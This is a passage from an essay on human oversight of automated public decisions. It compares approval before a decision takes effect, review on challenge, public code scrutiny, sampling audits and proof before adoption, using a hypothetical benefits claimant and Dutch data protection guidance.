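| Sampling audit | Trained officials, at regular intervals | Randomly chosen cases, and power to have the program changed | The statute's purpose as time passes |
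| Proof before adoption | The agency, then the public or an elected body | Tests of the program and its reviewers together, and power to refuse the system | The accountability of whoever chose the system |

### Approval before a decision takes effect

The most familiar proposal is to have an official approve every deduction. In its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that for such approval to be meaningful, officials should consider all the relevant facts, including those the algorithm can't take in, and should sometimes contact the person concerned. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a human reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

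The official reviewing Marta's case could not easily notice her dialysis, because her file doesn't mention it. Spending ten minutes on each of 40,000 files would take about 6,700 hours a year and would still miss it. Half-hour phone calls would probably reveal it, but would take 20,000 hours. Officials would also disagree about what counts as hardship, and each would need to understand both the law and the algorithm. Where that is too much for one person, the authority suggests a team.

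Much of the Dutch document concerns the conditions in which reviewers work. A risk score in red can suggest fraud before the official has considered anything else, and a daily quota leaves little time to think. Some reviewers are allowed to overrule an algorithm but don't know how. In another example, a manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to change the system. To keep reviewers attentive, the authority suggests that they decide some cases before seeing the algorithm's output. An agency could also mix random people into the cases the algorithm has flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review was flagged.

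*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of consultation responses, reports that some respondents thought officials should never receive a finished decision from an algorithm. Others warned against blaming individual reviewers for errors that come from wider choices, and against "policy washing", in which political decisions become part of a technology and nobody takes responsibility for them later. One suggestion was to give reviewers a way to record their disagreement with the algorithm.

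The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help in the form of questions and examples. The guidance does not settle what counts as a "decision" or when a decision affects someone significantly, so it can help an agency organise a review but not work out whether Article 22 of the GDPR requires one.

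In August 2025, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked the Belastingdienst, the tax authority behind the childcare benefits affair, for a plan under which flagging someone as a risk could have significant effects only after meaningful human intervention. The Belastingdienst acknowledged the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always happen, or that the agency could not yet show that it did.

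### What the reviewer sees

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, point out that an ordinary chat window shows a judge one answer from one model and hides how much the answer might vary. Seeing even a random answer can influence the judge's thinking. They recommend interfaces that show several answers side by side and archive them so that others can check the work. For long documents, the interface could highlight the important passages while keeping the full text, because a summary might leave out the detail that matters.

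If a judge asked the models whether the deduction would cause Marta hardship and got seven answers of "no" and three of "yes", the judge would at least see that the question was open. But if the models were given only Marta's file, all ten answers could be wrong for the same reason. The judge would also need more time to compare ten answers than to read one.

Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will use models most in hard cases, where uncertainty makes people more willing to rely on an answer and the models may be more likely to fail. They also cite a study of a Chinese court whose judges decided cases first and then asked a model to justify the outcome. The Dutch authority recommends deciding first, which prevents the model's answer from influencing the judge's first view. But a judge who then asks only for supporting arguments gives up the chance to discover a mistake, so it would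 be better to ask for the best case against the decision.

### Sending standards to a person

Citron argued that agencies should not automate decisions of this kind. They can often be recognized from the wording of the law, which might say that an official "may" act, use a term that requires weighing conflicting norms, or let people plead circumstances that software cannot anticipate. In Marta's case, the program would calculate the overpayment and an official would decide whether recovering it would cause hardship. Since officials can be prejudiced too, Citron suggested that the software list the factors to consider and require officials to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

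An agency could save time by sending officials only the close cases. If officials decided every case within €50 of the threshold, Marta would get a human decision, because she is €40 above it. A mother who had €660 left after rent and then paid €130 in fares would not, though she would be just as poor. The program would classify her case as easy, as it would Fuller's truck on the pedestal. An open question on the form, asking whether anything would make a deduction unusually difficult, could identify both women if a person or a language model read the answers.

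If 3,000 people a year gave answers that needed a half-hour interview, the interviews would take 1,500 hours a year. Routine cases would still be decided consistently, and decisions would vary mostly where the statute already required judgment. But officials who see only unusual cases may lose their sense of what ordinary hardship looks like.

### Review on challenge

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) argues that some decisions are simple enough to automate if people can appeal to a person who is reasonably close "in space and time" to the computer's decision. Its examples include a ticket for a driver filmed passing a red light and an online application for a fishing licence. Delay would matter to Marta, who loses another €80 each month unless the agency suspends the deduction while it considers her appeal.

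The reviewer's powers matter even more. A reviewer who can only check the program's work will find that €640 is more than €600, and Marta will lose. One who can hear new evidence and disregard the €600 threshold can apply the statute's own word, "hardship". If the legislature had put the €600 in the statute, the reviewer would need an equitable power to depart from it. In baseball's challenge format, by contrast, a machine reviews the umpire's call, which makes sense when the dispute is about where a ball went.

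The reviewer also has to hear from Marta. Citron found that benefits systems often did not keep a record of what claimants told agency workers, so people hearing an appeal could not examine the facts behind the decision. If the form never prompted Marta to mention the dialysis, the reviewer cannot tell from the record that a fact is missing.

Challenges to automated decisions can reveal systemic errors as well as correct individual ones, as Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note in recommendations on government use of automated systems. But the systemic errors are fixed only if the agency acts on what the challenges reveal, which did not happen with Robodebt.

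People also need to know what they can challenge. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026 on the content and timing of explanations for automated decisions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). If the agency wrote to Marta that it had counted only her rent, instead of just "no hardship found", she would know what to dispute.

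If 2% of the 40,000 people challenged their deductions, one-hour hearings would take 800 hours a year. Reviewing only challenged decisions takes the agency little time largely because the other 39,200 people don't appeal. It also makes outcomes less consistent, since two families with the same hospital fares may pay different amounts if only one appeals. Reviewers need enough legal expertise and independence to reject the agency's reading of the statute.

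### Public scrutiny of the code

Everyone in Marta's position would benefit if somebody noticed the missing travel costs before the program launched. Citron wanted the public to be able to see encoded rules and comment on them, as with other general rules. Few people can read code, but interested groups could hire experts who can. A patients' organisation that learned of the €600 test might well ask about journeys to hospital. Suppliers may object that their code is a trade secret, but Colorado could not have made that objection about its tables of rules, because state employees had written them.

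Individual hearings are a poor substitute for this scrutiny. Citron argued that the cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* works badly for software. Suppose an expert would charge €30,000 to work out how the program treats hardship. Marta would lose €960 a year, so nobody would pay for this in her case alone. But 400 people in the same position would together lose €384,000 a year, far more than the expert's fee. Citron therefore proposed an "inquisitorial" form of quality control, in which officials look for errors themselves instead of waiting for claimants to prove them.

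Publishing the rules and the reasons for them would also help courts. American judges generally reject reasons that an agency comes up with after making a rule, so it would usually be too late for the agency to ask its programmers why they chose €600 once somebody sues. Citron thought that courts should not defer at all to policy changes that programmers made while writing code. In practice, such changes got more deference than ordinary rules because they were hard to discover and people trusted the computer.

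Reviewing a system before launch avoids the inconsistency that giving officials more discretion can cause. But it takes months, needs people who understand both code and law, and could delay repairs if the agency had to consult on every change. Reviewers also can't find a problem that nobody has imagined, such as whether a toy car counts as a vehicle in Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park.

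### Sampling audits

An audit can reveal problems that nobody foresaw. Suppose trained officials draw 500 of the 40,000 decisions at random each year, interview the people concerned and decide the cases afresh. If 1% of all cases involve hospital travel that the program ignored, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one. At half an hour each, the interviews take 250 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to read every file. They also reveal more than the files would, since auditors who relied on the files would agree with the program about Marta.

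Sampling is probably the cheapest way to make the measurements that Ho and colleagues think due process requires. But Marta has only a one in 80 chance of being in the sample, and the audit helps her only if the agency then searches for similar cases and returns the money. Sampling may also miss rare problems. If only four people a year have a particular problem, the sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

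The auditors must be experienced enough that their decisions are worth comparing with the program's. Some cases also need two independent decisions, as with the panels of judges in the landlord example.

### Proof before adoption

Green would make agencies justify a program before they use it. An agency would first have to show that the program belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the program's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs, and on how trustworthy the program has proved in open and rigorous tests:

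| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy program | People decide, with help from the program only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy program | The program decides most or all cases | People decide, with help from the program only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the program will work together, the agency would then have to show that this improves decisions. Researchers would test the combination in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The agency would publish the results and its plans for monitoring, and need approval from the public or an elected body. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

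Deciding what counts as hardship takes a lot of discretion, so under Green's proposal a person would decide Marta's case and the program would at most assist. The tests might also expose the €600 threshold, but only if they included a case like hers and let the practitioner learn about the dialysis.

Green matched algorithms with decisions that require little discretion because he assumed algorithms follow predetermined rules. Language models do this less, but the proposal can accommodate them because it allows a trustworthy program to help with discretionary decisions if the evidence supports it. The laboratory tests are a weaker part of the plan. Field trials have given more mixed results, so an agency should probably also run a small pilot with real cases.

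Green's proposal requires research skills that a small town is unlikely to have, and it delays good programs along with bad ones. It doesn't make officials more consistent, but the tests would show how much they disagree. Its main advantage is that the people who chose the system have to defend it. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. The proposal would make it harder for an agency to make both claims.

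### One reviewer, nine jobs

Lawmakers often expect a single official to provide most of these protections. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that it is a mistake to add a person to a system simply because people are better at some tasks and machines at others. The two affect each other, and lawmakers rarely specify what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, which would require very different things in Marta's case:

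| Role | What the official would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors, bias or results that don't fit the circumstances | Knowledge of the dialysis, and power to cancel the deduction |
| Taking over when the system fails | The ability to pay people without it |
| Justifying the decision | Insight into how the program reached it, but no power to change it |
| Protecting Marta's dignity | At least enough time to listen to her |
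| Being accountable | Power, information, judgment and time |
| Standing in for regulators, as a sign that somebody has done something | Only to be there |
| Slowing the system down | Permission to be slow |
| Keeping a human job | The job |
| Helping Marta deal with the system | The ability to translate between her and the program |

One person can fill several of these roles, but some conflict. An official who both corrects the program and justifies its results to Marta has to doubt those results and also defend them. An official who is there to slow the system down can't also meet a daily quota. Officials who are accountable only for the debts they cancel have a good reason to let doubtful deductions stand.

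Holding a person accountable can also protect the system from criticism. Ten sailors died in 2017 when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel. A screen that did not clearly show which station was steering had confused the crew. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then installed a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which role they want the human reviewer to fill and regulate the whole system accordingly. American railway rules, for instance, require the designers of automatic train-stopping systems to allow for how little information an operator can process at once. A similar rule for welfare software might have made its designers consider how an official would find out about Marta's son.

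### Apparent and actual involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish apparent human involvement from actual involvement. Crootof and colleagues give an example of involvement that is only apparent, a clerk at a motor vehicle office who can answer complaints only with "that's all the computer will let me do". If Marta met a sympathetic clerk with no power to cancel the deduction, she might believe that somebody had considered her case and never appeal, even though the clerk had done nothing to improve the decision. Human involvement can also be real but invisible. Somebody chose the €600 threshold, for example, but Marta will probably never learn who.

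Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, suggests that lawmakers may settle for the appearance of human oversight because oversight is easy to require and observe. It can therefore become a value in itself, an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Any of the forms of review can become such a shell. An agency can publish code that nobody outside it understands, hold appeals at which the reviewer must apply the €600 test, or audit files without speaking to any claimant.

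Koulu also asks what the law would lose if human decision-makers became overseers, and focuses on their discretion and their encounter with the person whose case they decide. Part of the loss may be the slowness of legal procedure. Koulu cites Rouvroy's argument that pauses and apparent inefficiencies in court may give judges time to think. That argument could be used to excuse almost any backlog, and sending Marta's letter more slowly would not help her. But a phone call to check her rent might be the only time she mentions the dialysis, and an agency focused on efficiency would quickly abolish that call.
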